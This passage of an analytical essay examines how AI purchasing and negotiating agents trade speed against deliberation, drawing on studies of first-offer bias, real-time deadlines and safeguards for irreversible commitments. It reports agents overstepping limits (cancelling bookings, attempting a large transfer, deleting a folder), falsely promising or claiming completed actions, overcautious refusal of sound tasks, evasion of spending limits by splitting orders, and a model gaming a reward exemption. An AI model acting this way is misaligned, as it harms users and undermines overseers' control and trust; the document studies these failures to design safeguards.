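where $V$ is what meeting the request is worth, $F$ is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the price. The researchers set $V$ at twice the average price. A customer whose meal normally costs $20 therefore gains $20 from a complete order at that price, and loses $20 if one dish is missing.

The assistants chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and a Claude Sonnet model always chose the first. Bansal and colleagues found that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, larger than any other competitive factor they measured. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4.1, which chose the first contractor to reply 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. When a proposal arrived mattered more than its place in the search results, which hardly affected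 the strongest models.

The figure compares early proposals with late ones, so it doesn't show how much worse an early proposal could be and still win, although the paper's abstract describes the result as an advantage of speed over quality. The test of search order used three identical businesses. If their proposals were also equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first.

Another result suggests that accepting early proposals can leave customers worse off. When assistants received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list brings in more early proposals from unsuitable businesses, which the assistants then accept. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result applies to a buyer that reasons little before committing.

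A minimum thinking time would affect buyers and sellers differently. Suppose a chair supplier's agent has to think for 40 seconds before it quotes, and two rivals reply sooner. If the buyer behaves like GPT-4.1, the supplier's chance of winning the order falls from 60% to about 13%. On an order that would earn $3,000, the delay costs the supplier about $1,400 on average. The hotel group's buying agent may well gain from having to think for 40 seconds before it accepts, because more proposals arrive in the meantime.

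### Do newer agents still take the first offer?

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels and repeated each choice with the order changed. Five small open-weight models took whichever hotel came first 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose based on the hotels themselves, although they differed in which features they favored. On the same two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

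The models received all the hotels at once and had no early offer to accept, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts the marketplace finding. It does suggest that most models can compare offers that arrive together. List order may still matter, as *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shopping agents have a strong bias towards the first option.

Naming a price first can also help. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyers that made the first offer on a camera paid less on average than buyers that waited for the seller's price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a simulated market pulled later offers towards it, even those from the other side. But an agent can work out its opening price in advance, so this advantage doesn't require it to think quickly.

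In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, the agents took about three rounds to settle, which reduced the value they captured from about 95% of the possible total to about 66%. Ideal bargainers would have settled in one round if the buyer opened, or one and a half on average if the seller did. Which side opened made little difference to the total value. After discounting for delay, the agents captured 66.7% of the possible value when the buyer went first and 65.8% when the seller did.

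### Hiring negotiations against the clock

Rounds are only a rough measure of time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) used a real clock. Two copies of a model played a personnel manager and a job candidate, who had to agree on seven issues, including salary, holiday and start date. Each had a private table of points, and some trades between issues helped both sides. Either could walk away to an alternative worth 4,500 points.

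The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The simulation also deducted speaking time at 150 words a minute, so a 93-word message used 37 seconds on top of the time the model needed to generate it. The agents knew this rule.

When GPT-5.1-chat-latest received the total time only at the start, it closed 12 of 300 deals, or 4%. When each message also showed the seconds remaining, it closed 97, or 32%. The offers were worth almost the same in both cases, but the odds of acceptance for an offer of a given value were more than six times as high when the messages showed the time remaining.

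The model was perfectly able to negotiate. With a limit of five to nine messages instead of a clock, it closed 98% to 100% of deals. (A message limit is easier to manage, because a long message costs no more than a short one.)

The agents closed more deals when the researchers replaced the countdown with a line in every message saying that the deadline was approaching and telling them to act with urgency. The line never changed and gave no information about how much time was left. A supplier could write the same line, so a harness that passes on the time should take it from its own clock and label anything the supplier writes about deadlines as the supplier's claim.

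In May 2026 the researchers also tried telling agents to estimate the elapsed time themselves before each action.

| Deals closed | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time only | 1.7% | 43.3% | 16.3% |
| Told to estimate the time | 35.7% | 55.7% | 14.3% |
| Countdown | 23.7% | 70.3% | 35.3% |

The instruction helped one model more than a countdown did, helped another less, and slightly harmed the third. Repeating the original time limit in every message helped all three less than the countdown. The countdown itself led to statistically significant improvements in only five of ten model configurations. In a harder negotiation, it raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's closure rate only from zero to between 3% and 5% at the longer deadlines. An operator would have to test the cue on the model it plans to use.

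### Thinking and talking use the same clock

The other models in the study show how an agent can spend its time. The first three columns of figures come from runs without a countdown.

| | Reasoning tokens per message | Words per message | Messages per negotiation | Deals closed, without → with countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 106 | 5.8 | 44.7% → 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0 | 48 | 7.7 | 31.3% → 31.7% |
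| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 2,555 | 49 | 1.9 | 0% → 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1,498 | 99 | 3.8 | 12.3% → 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1,792 | 141 | 2.5 | 1.0% → 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61 | 216 | 2.7 | 0.3% → 2.7% |

Qwen3-8B gives the clearest comparison, because only the reasoning setting changed. With reasoning on, the model ran out of time after exchanging no more than about two messages, and it closed no deals. GPT-5 had the same problem, with about 1,800 reasoning tokens and 2.5 messages per negotiation.

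But GPT-5.1 did just as badly with hardly any reasoning. Its average message was 216 words long and took 86 seconds to "speak". Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off wrote messages almost as long and closed no deals. An operator who needs to save time could start by shortening the agent's messages, at least where a person has to hear or read them.

A closed deal is also not necessarily a good one. Qwen3-8B's last offers were worth an average of 9,108 points to the two sides combined without reasoning, and 19,058 with it. The two sides would get a total of 9,000 points from their alternatives outside the negotiation, so the faster version's last offers were on average hardly better than both sides walking away. These averages include offers that nobody accepted, and the values varied widely, so the signed deals may have been better.

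Better offers don't help much if they come too late, however. With a countdown, GPT-5's last offers averaged 21,796 points and GPT-4.1's 18,644. Suppose that signed deals resemble last offers, and that both sides fall back on their alternatives when time runs out. GPT-4.1, closing 72% of deals, then averages

$$0.72 \times 18{,}644 + 0.28 \times 9{,}000 \approx 15{,}900$$

points, while GPT-5, closing 3.3%, averages about 9,400. GPT-5 would need to close 54% of its deals to catch up.

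### What a pause would cost

No agent in the study had to deliberate for a minimum time, but a compulsory pause of 60 seconds should cost roughly as much as a deadline 60 seconds shorter. The results at different deadlines therefore give an estimate of its price. These are the shares of deals closed with a countdown:

| | 240 seconds | 300 seconds | 360 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33% | 86% | 97% |
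| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 8% | 33% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 9% | 19% | 52% |

A 60-second pause would lower GPT-4.1's deal rate by 11 percentage points in a six-minute negotiation and by 53 points in a five-minute one. Deal rates still dropped steeply at short deadlines when the researchers stopped counting speaking time against the clock. GPT-5.1-chat-latest then closed every deal with two minutes or more, 96% with 60 seconds, 84% with 30 and 3% with 15. A pause that left it two minutes would therefore not have lowered its deal rate.

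The time an agent loses depends as much on how often it has to pause as on how long each pause lasts. A minimum pause of 40 seconds before each of seven messages would use 280 seconds of a five-minute negotiation, compared with 40 seconds if the pause were required only once, before the agent accepts.

### Games that keep running

Real-time games show the same loss more directly. In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models fight each other in a war game on a hexagonal grid. Kimi-K2-Thinking won every match and ranked first of 14 models when the game paused for each move, but it won 21% and ranked 17th of 18 when the game ran continuously. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B won 50% of its turn-based matches and 41.8% of its real-time ones, while the faster version's win rate rose from 23.1% in turn-based play to 72.8% in real time.

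The two leagues had different opponents, so a model's win rates aren't strictly comparable between them, but it is hard to explain why the two Qwen3 versions swapped places without a difference in speed. A model's speed also depends on the computers it runs on. The researchers attribute part of GLM-4.6's first place in the real-time league to fast hosting.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six games, including Tetris and Snake. When the games paused while it thought, GPT-6.1 Sol at medium effort beat Jev, a small, fast model that scores a list of possible actions, in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds to respond, while Jev took about half a second. Speed alone wasn't enough, though, as another fast model averaged only 1.65. None of the 13 models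 tested averaged above 16.62.

Agents in these games can lose because of delays far shorter than those in most purchases. In a snake game, the snake can hit a wall while the model is thinking, but a supplier can usually wait a minute for a buyer's reply. The results apply best where agents compete for something scarce.

### Deciding before the clock starts

An agent can avoid much of this loss by deliberating before anyone makes it an offer. The hotel group's agent could work out the highest price it would pay, known as its reservation value, and the terms it must refuse. It might decide to pay at most $100 a chair and to reject any offer that lacks a valid fire certificate or requires a non-refundable deposit. At the speed and price assumed earlier, 50,000 tokens of preparation would take just over eight minutes and cost a dollar. When the 30-second offer arrives, the agent only has to check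 it against these limits, which might take 300 tokens, or three seconds.

A reservation value is not enough, because it doesn't tell the agent when to stop bargaining. The agents in the hiring study knew what their alternatives were worth. GPT-5.1-chat-latest still let most deals lapse, although its last offers were worth more than twice the two alternatives together. So the agent should also prepare a rule for accepting. Suppose the offer on the table is worth $x$, a counter-offer might add $g$, the alternative is worth $r$, and $s$ is the chance of still reaching a deal in time. Going on is better when

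$$s\,(x + g) + (1 - s)\,r > x, \qquad \text{that is, when } s > \frac{x - r}{x + g - r}.$$

With $x = 9{,}700$, $r = 4{,}500$ and a hoped-for gain of 500 points, the agent should make a counter-offer only if it is at least 91% sure of closing the deal afterwards. An agent that closes 4% of its deals should accept the offer.

An agent's prepared list covers only the clauses it foresaw. If the contract contains any others, the agent has to think about them during the negotiation, ask for more time or refuse. The list may also be out of date. For example, a limit of $100 set in March could be far too generous by June.

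### A slow process beside a fast one

Another approach is to run a slow planning model and a fast one at the same time. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built such a system, called AgileThinker, in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. The planner reasons without interruption. Near the end of each game step, the fast model reads the latest state and whatever the planner has written so far, then picks a move.

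The researchers tested AgileThinker, which combines a planner with a fast model, on three games that advanced after a fixed number of tokens. When that allowance fell from 32,000 tokens a step to 4,000, the planner alone dropped from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while AgileThinker dropped from 0.90 to 0.58. The fast model alone responded in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. Cutting the planner's reasoning short worked worst. In one comparison it scored 0.01, against 0.39 for the fast model, because a truncated reply usually contained no move.

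AgileThinker also came first in all three games when Wen and colleagues ran them in real time, but each step lasted six minutes. The 30-second chair offer allowed time for about 2,300 tokens, fewer than in the tightest setting they tried.

A purchasing agent could use the same division of labour from the start of a negotiation. The slow planner would read the specification and the contract while the fast model asked questions and discussed price. However, the fast model might act on the planner's unfinished reasoning. For instance, it might accept the chairs because the planner has approved the foam, even though the planner hasn't yet checked the fire standard. The harness could prevent this by blocking acceptance until the planner finishes.

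The slow process can also work between attempts, as in Pan and colleagues' TORSI. GPT-6.1 Sol studies games that Jev has lost, tries other moves from saved positions with the game paused, and writes instructions for Jev to follow next time. Jev tries drafts of these instructions at full speed, and a new set replaces the old one only if it scores higher on separate games.

Two rounds of this process raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. The gain depended on the practice. In a one-round test, instructions written only from records of failed games produced an average of 13.08, while adding both kinds of practice raised it to 19.35. The same instructions also raised the averages of three other models, although one of them got worse at two games.

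Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs situations it can replay. An operator can replay the documents from a past purchase and check whether an agent with new instructions would have caught the missing fire certificate. But the operator can't find out how the supplier would have responded to a different counter-offer without simulating the supplier. In both this method and the real-time training described earlier, the slow learning happens outside the live deal.

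### A 60-second offer window

The remaining option is to change the market so that a fast reply gives no advantage. Suppose the hotel group's agent asks three suppliers for offers on 400 chairs, and its harness holds all offers for 60 seconds before showing any to the model.

| Supplier | Offer arrives after | Price per chair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 seconds | $96 | $38,400 |
| B | 20 seconds | $93 | $37,200 |
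| C | 45 seconds | $90 | $36,000 |

An agent that takes the first offer pays $38,400. With the window, it can compare all three and, if the chairs are equally suitable, save $2,400 by choosing C. With 5 seconds for lookups and 200 tokens for the reply, each supplier's agent has room for

$$100 \times (60 - 5) - 200 = 5{,}300$$

reasoning tokens, enough for the 4,000-token minimum used as an example earlier. Supplier A gains nothing from replying in three seconds and would do better to use the rest of the minute working out whether it can beat $96. The hotel's agent needs time too, so the offers should stay open for perhaps another minute after the window closes.

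Offers should stay sealed until the window closes, because a supplier who can see the others' offers has a reason to wait until the last second and undercut the lowest by a dollar. The harness should also shuffle the offers, or a model that favours the top of a list will replace one arbitrary winner with another.

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that stock exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, to end a costly race for speed among trading firms. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) explains that these auctions divide time into intervals of length $T$ and execute all the orders from each interval together at its end, at a single price. If some orders can't be filled, one that arrived at the start of the interval has the same chance as one that arrived at the end.

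Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested batch intervals as short as a tenth of a second, which suits trading software but gives a language model time for only about ten tokens. For agents that deliberate, the interval has to be longer than the deliberation. Longer intervals make orders wait longer, and the people who most need a quick answer lose the most from the wait. With a 60-second interval, an order that arrives at a random moment waits 30 seconds on average, and one that arrives a second late waits 59 seconds for the next batch.

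A buyer can introduce an offer window on its own, but suppliers can still set short deadlines. If A's offer lasts 30 seconds, it expires long before the window closes. Suppose the hotel group would pay up to $100 a chair. Accepting A's offer is then worth $1,600 to the group and C's is worth $4,000, so waiting has the higher expected value if the chance of an offer like C's is above 40%. That may be a reasonable bet with three competing suppliers, but not with only one.

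When something is scarce, the seller has to introduce a window for collecting requests. An airline could spend a minute collecting requests for the last seat on a flight and then draw lots, which would give slow and fast agents the same chance. But the airline sells the seat either way, so it has little reason to make anyone wait.

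## Which commitments should carry a minimum

Because a minimum of deliberation can cost an agent a scarce deal, a designer has to pick out the commitments that justify the delay, and there may not be many. In a sample of about a million tool calls by agents running on Claude, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. (Claude did the classifying, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share for a purchasing agent is probably higher.)

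### Irreversible actions taken without a pause

A list of such commitments is needed because agents don't reliably hold back when they should. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail that made it right to go ahead with one and wrong to go ahead with the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs, while acting at random would score at most 25%. On average, the models went ahead correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and held back on 59.1% of those they shouldn't have.

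The models were no more careful when a task would change something. They held back on 58.5% of the flawed tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of the flawed tasks that only involved providing information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account and failed only because it held $4,825.33. Gemini 3 Flash copied a file into an archive, then deleted the entire documents folder, including the archive.

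The users had asked for the transfer and the deletion, so counting these as failures assumes that a careful assistant would have checked first. A stronger objection to a minimum is that, in tasks where the warning sign appeared only in a tool's output, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already received that output. More time to look would not have helped those agents unless they also took account of what they found.

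Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to do things such as cancel a named passenger's flight when two reservations matched the name. When the search displayed one reservation but gave the total as two, 23 of 36 earlier agents cancelled the visible one in more than half of their runs. When it displayed both, only six agents cancelled one that often. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra opened the second reservation every time and never cancelled either.

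More reasoning made a large difference to one of the earlier models, gpt-oss-120b. It opened the second reservation in under 10% of runs at low effort and in over 90% at high effort. At high effort, it cancelled in fewer than 5% of runs when two reservations matched, and in nearly all runs when only one did. This is closer to a direct test of a deliberation floor than the experiments on games and refusals, because the model could not undo the cancellation and the added reasoning made it hold back only when the request was ambiguous. However, the result comes from one open-weight model in a simulation.

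Reasoning did not help when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another. The three newest models cancelled in 93% to 100% of those runs. Zhao and colleagues propose that, for every assumption behind an action, the agent must have seen that it holds, had the user settle it, or told the user about it while there was still time to undo the action.

When Zhao and colleagues made the cancellation reversible, agents that had held back became more willing to cancel. But agents often failed to tell the user about the other reservation. Of the 12 that cancelled despite a count of two, 11 mentioned it in at most half of those runs. Being able to undo an action helps users little if they don't know there is anything to undo, so the harness should report such actions itself.

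### What users want to approve

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. The students rated each task from 1 to 5 for trust and for how much they wanted the agent to ask first. An email that the agent wrote and sent to a professor averaged 3.10 for trust and 4.65 for asking first. A check on which file to submit for a grade, which the researchers considered higher stakes, averaged 3.80 and 2.40.

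The email reached someone else and the students couldn't take it back, whereas the file check only gave them advice they could verify. All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still wanted a pause before it went out.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that irreversibility combined with visibility to outsiders probably explains the demand for approval, and that high stakes alone do not. They acknowledge that the two tasks also differed in other ways. The students rated the agent less successful on the email than on the file check (3.70 against 4.80), which may explain some of the lower trust.

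### Six criteria

The criteria and table that follow are a proposal built from this evidence, not an existing standard.

The first criterion is that the commitment would be expensive to undo. A designer could set a threshold, say $500, for the full cost of getting out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an undo by its consequences, since restoring a file on one computer doesn't withdraw a version that is already public. At the $500 threshold, thinking that lowers the chance of a mistake by 2 percentage points is worth $10. That is well above the cost of the tokens, but not enough to justify a serious risk of losing a good deal.

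*Metis AI* (2026) gives a further reason, taken from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Being able to choose when to make an irreversible commitment is like holding a financial option, and committing uses it up. The commitment therefore has to be worth more than waiting to learn more, even if its expected value is positive.

A commitment should also carry a minimum if it affects people who never agreed to it, since the operator has less reason to protect them. Threats of harm should carry one too, because most of the damage they do occurs only if they fail.

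Commitments that last a long time or cover many future cases should carry a minimum because one mistake keeps repeating. So should commitments that many copies of an agent would make at once, because the copies can all make the same mistake. If 1,000 independent buyers each have a 1% chance of choosing a bad supplier, about ten will choose one. If the buyers are copies that always choose alike, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats this kind of risk separately, grading most actions by how hard they are to undo but labeling creating or delegating to other agents "amplifying".

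The last criterion is whether the urgency comes from the counterpart, who may profit from haste. That alone shouldn't trigger a minimum for a lamp that the buyer can return. For anything non-returnable, it should trigger a minimum even below $500 and rule out any exception for emergencies.

### Two levels of deliberation

A fact check is enough for most purchases. The agent looks up a short list of facts and compares them with its principal's requirements. At 100 tokens a second, 1,000 tokens of reasoning, five seconds of lookups and a 200-token reply take 17 seconds, so the agent can finish before a 30-second offer expires.

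An agent should deliberate fully before any commitment that is a threat, affects outsiders, lasts a long time or would be made by many copies of the agent. The results of these commitments depend on how other people will respond and on what may change later, which the agent can't look up. It has to consider the alternatives, the counterpart's likely response, how to exit and who else is affected. This might take the 4,000 tokens used as an example earlier, but the agent meets the minimum by considering all four questions, however many tokens that takes. A person should also approve any commitment that exceeds the agent's spending limit or has two of the features that call for full deliberation.

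| Commitment | Criteria met | Proposed minimum | What it must cover | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returnable purchase, such as a $40 lamp | None | None | Nothing beforehand; the harness reports the purchase and the return deadline | Buy it |
| Order for 400 chairs on a 30-second offer | Expensive to undo; counterpart's urgency | Fact check | Fire certificate, price elsewhere, return terms | Let the offer lapse |
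| Cancelling a booking | Expensive to undo | Fact check | Whether it is the right booking, whether a replacement is available | Keep the booking |
| Promise to order again in March | Expensive to undo | Fact check | Authority, budget and means to keep it; what would release the group | Promise nothing yet |
| Giving a supplier guests' contact details | Affects outsiders; expensive to undo | Full deliberation | Whether guests agreed, how to manage without the details, how guests can object | Withhold the details |
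| Three-year exclusive contract | Lasts long; expensive to undo | Full deliberation and a person's approval | Rival suppliers, the supplier's conduct once it has no competition, exit clauses, effects on each hotel | Don't sign; offer a single order |
| Private threat to drop a supplier | Threatens harm | Full deliberation | What the group will do if the supplier refuses, effects on hotels awaiting deliveries | Ask for the lower price without the threat |
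| Public threat to drop a supplier | Threatens harm; affects outsiders; expensive to undo | Full deliberation and a person's approval | The same, plus the supplier's staff and other customers, and how to retract it | Say nothing in public |
| Permanent rule for every copy of the agent | Lasts long; many copies | Full deliberation and a person's approval | The worst case it covers, how counterparts could exploit it, who can repeal it | Decide the present case only |

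The last column mostly favours whichever option is easier to undo, which isn't always doing nothing. If a contract renews for three years unless the group gives notice by midnight, staying silent commits the group to another three years. An agent that runs out of time should give notice, as long as the group could sign again later.

The check on promises covers whether the agent has the means to keep them, because agents often don't. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder the next morning. Four small open-weight models had no tools for this, and their instructions didn't mention their limits. In 45.9% of replies, they promised something they couldn't do or claimed to have already done it. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%. The harness can catch these promises before they are sent by checking the agent's tools and settings,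 which determine whether it can keep them.

### One agent and three commitments

Suppose the hotel group's purchasing agent can order the 400 chairs at $92 each, sign a three-year exclusive contract with the supplier, or threaten to take the group's business elsewhere. The figures are invented.

Sending the chairs back would cost $5,000, so the order needs a fact check. The agent looks for the fire certificate, compares the price with the last two quotes and reads the return terms. If it can't find the certificate within 30 seconds, it lets the offer lapse. If the order is above the agent's spending limit, a person also has to approve it, and the 13 seconds left after the check may not be enough.

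The exclusive contract needs full deliberation. Say there is an 80% chance that the supplier is reliable, in which case the contract saves the group $60,000, and a 20% chance that it isn't, in which case the contract costs the group $100,000. Signing today is worth, on average,

$$0.8 \times 60{,}000 - 0.2 \times 100{,}000 = \$28{,}000.$$

An agent that considers only signing now or never signing would therefore sign. But suppose it could first place a trial order that would reveal whether the supplier is reliable. Signing only after a good trial is worth $0.8 \times 60{,}000 = \$48{,}000$, less the cost of the delay. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than $20,000. If the delay costs nothing, but the supplier might withdraw the contract, waiting is still better as long as there is more than a 58% chance that the offer stays open.

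After signing, a supplier that knows the group can't buy elsewhere has less reason to hold its prices or deliver on time, so the agent should also look for a price cap and a right to leave after repeated late deliveries. If time runs out, the agent offers to buy the 400 chairs under an ordinary order.

For the threat, the agent would write that the supplier must accept $85 a chair or lose the account. If the supplier gives way, the group saves $2,800 on this order. If it refuses, carrying out the threat costs the group, say, $10,000 in switching costs. With $p$ as the chance that the supplier gives way, the threat is worthwhile only if

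$$2{,}800\,p > 10{,}000\,(1 - p), \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.78.$$

Backing down would avoid the $10,000 but make the group's next threat less believable. An agent with no time to estimate $p$ can ask whether $85 is possible while making clear that it isn't rejecting the current offer.

### Large commitments made in small pieces

An agent can avoid a threshold, perhaps unintentionally, by splitting a commitment into smaller ones. An agent with a $5,000 limit per order could buy all 400 chairs without anyone's approval by placing eight orders of 50, each costing $4,600.

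A cumulative limit is the usual remedy. In a worked example from *Provable Compliance* (2026), a company's purchasing agent may spend up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month. The monthly limit would stop the sixth order of chairs, which would bring the total to $27,600. *Provable Authority* (2026) adds that a $50,000 proposal to a new vendor needs two people's approval, and that their approval doesn't raise the agent's limit for next time.

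Spending limits don't catch every commitment that is split into smaller ones. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a support agent with a $500 limit is asked for a $1,200 refund. The limit blocks the full refund, but a partial one could still go through unless a separate rule requires, for example, a manager's authorisation. Delegation can have a similar effect, because a series of minor delegations can end in actions the user never agreed to (*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). The paper measures this drift as the share of the last agent's permissions that fall outside the original consent.

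The harness should therefore add up related commitments to the same counterpart, including those made by sub-agents, and apply the minimum the total requires. Messages are harder to add up, because several mild ones can together amount to a threat. Anthropic judged each tool call separately, so its 0.8% figure would also leave out small steps that are binding only when taken together.

Splitting a commitment into shorter ones can also be a good idea. Twelve quarterly contracts cover the same three years as the exclusive contract, but the group can leave after any of them. The agent should need less deliberation for each, provided none commits the group to the next.

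### A list that makes agents useless

A long list of protected commitments could make an agent too cautious to be useful. When Liu and colleagues added strong instructions to verify every request and stop if anything was wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 held back on 92.9% of flawed tasks, up from 79.0%. But the share of sound tasks on which it went ahead correctly fell from 76.1% to 56.4%. The same instructions helped Gemini 3 Flash, which had been far too ready to act. The share of task pairs in which it got both tasks right rose from 40.1% to 62.9%.

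General caution therefore helps some models and harms others. A short list limits the harm because it excludes searches, drafts and returnable purchases, and the fact check requires particular facts instead of a cautious attitude. The list must also be simple enough for people to use. Pochampally and colleagues warn that users faced with too many detailed permissions may choose settings that are far too loose or too strict.

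The operator can check whether the list is too long by recording how often each minimum changes a decision. If the fact check stops none of several thousand cancellations, the operator could raise the threshold for them. This method is unreliable for rare disasters, because a loss that happens once in 10,000 cases will often not appear in several thousand.

### When waiting is the irreversible act

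In an emergency, a required pause could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Suppose a pipe bursts in one of the hotels at night, and the only available plumber charges a non-refundable $800 call-out fee. The fee is above the $500 threshold, so the agent must run a fact check first. That check takes seventeen seconds and would make little difference to the damage, but a whole floor could flood if the agent had to wait until morning for a manager's approval.

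In emergencies, waiting for human approval is usually a bigger problem than deliberation, so an exception should relax the approval requirement first. The operator could let the agent spend up to a fixed amount without approval if something other than the counterpart confirms the emergency. This could be a leak sensor, but not a plumber's claim that the price doubles in a minute. The harness should report the booking immediately so that a person can cancel it if the plumber hasn't set out.

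Even the fact check may be too slow in some cases, such as booking the last seat on a flight. The agent could then do most of the checking before it searches, and choose a refundable fare or a temporary hold if the airline offers one.

No set of exceptions will cover every emergency. In explaining its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that fixed rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore relies mostly on judgement and keeps absolute rules for a few especially high-stakes behaviours. A minimum can make a purchasing agent miss an emergency, so an operator whose agent often deals with emergencies should set the thresholds higher.

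## Enforcing a minimum and detecting empty compliance

A list of protected commitments does nothing by itself, because the effort settings that operators now use don't guarantee a minimum amount of thinking. Someone could enforce a minimum during training, while the model generates its reasoning, or in the harness. With each option, somebody can still lower the minimum, and the model can still show empty compliance by going through the required deliberation without letting it affect the decision.

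### Keeping a model from stopping

A reasoning model generates a special marker when it has finished thinking. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this marker in a method called budget forcing. If the marker comes too early, the software that runs the model replaces it with the word "Wait", and the model continues. In the paper's example, a model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

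*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a method in which the software keeps adding "Wait" until the reasoning reaches an exact total, such as 4,096 tokens. A minimum token count is therefore easy to enforce.

The extra tokens may not help much. On 30 competition problems, budget forcing raised the score of Muennighoff and colleagues' model from 50% to 57%, or two more problems. The improvement levelled off once the software had blocked the marker six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the model's performance rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. Most of the apparent benefit of longer thinking came from comparing full-length reasoning with reasoning that the software had cut short.

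One likely reason is that reflection rarely changes a model's answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that, on mathematics problems, over 90% of models' later reflections confirmed the answer they already had, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all of them formatting errors. A purchasing agent that has decided to buy the chairs might use its required tokens to go over its reasons for buying them.

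Whoever runs the model controls this minimum. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can add budget forcing and quickly remove it. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can't block the marker that ends thinking, so the provider would have to offer a minimum as a setting.

### Lifting the length penalty for binding decisions

A developer could also stop teaching the model to be brief where brevity is dangerous. Under the simple length penalty described earlier, a correct answer of $l$ tokens earns $1 - \gamma l$. Now divide those tokens into $l_o$, which the agent spends on ordinary steps, and $l_b$, which it spends deciding whether to make a binding commitment. If the penalty applies only to ordinary steps, the expected reward is

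$$p(l_o + l_b)\,(1 - \gamma\, l_o).$$

In the earlier worked example, the short style used 500 tokens and was right 97% of the time, while the long style used 3,000 and was right 99%. Suppose each style uses 400 of its tokens on ordinary steps. With $\gamma = 0.0001$, the short style's reward is $0.97 \times 0.96 = 0.931$ and the long style's is $0.99 \times 0.96 = 0.950$. Under the original penalty the rewards were 0.9215 and 0.693, so with the exemption, training favours the long style instead of the short one.

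This is a suggestion, not an established method, and the model could exploit it by doing its ordinary reasoning in the exempt part. Moving all 400 tokens there would raise the long style's reward from 0.950 to 0.99 without improving any decision. With no penalty, even a tiny gain in accuracy would also justify any amount of thinking, so training would need deadlines like those in the games Schneider and colleagues used.

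The exemption removes a pressure to be brief, but it doesn't create a minimum. A developer could set one by giving no reward unless $l_b$ was at least 1,000, but filler would then earn the same reward as useful reasoning. Training a model to write a particular step may not help either. Ri and colleagues tested a method that trains models to include an assessment of harm in their reasoning. Three of the four models became more likely to comply with harmful requests, and all four refused more harmless ones.

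Most operators cannot retrain the model, so they could not remove the exemption it learned in training. They could still choose a low effort setting, which pushes the model back towards brevity.

### An order that needs a record

The harness is the most practical place to enforce a minimum check before a purchase, because purchases normally go through a tool that the harness controls. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) notes that current agent frameworks have no way to check an agent's beliefs before it acts. A harness could add one by refusing the order for 400 chairs unless a separate record contains answers to a few set questions. For the fact check proposed earlier, the record would give the location of the fire certificate, the last two quotes and the return terms.

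The harness can also override a low effort setting for that one call. Whether it can confirm the override depends on the model. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that responses from three GPT-5.6 models include the effort level used. But when a response contains no thinking and lists no thinking tokens, thinking may have been off, or an adaptive model may have skipped it. The harness can still refuse the order in either case.

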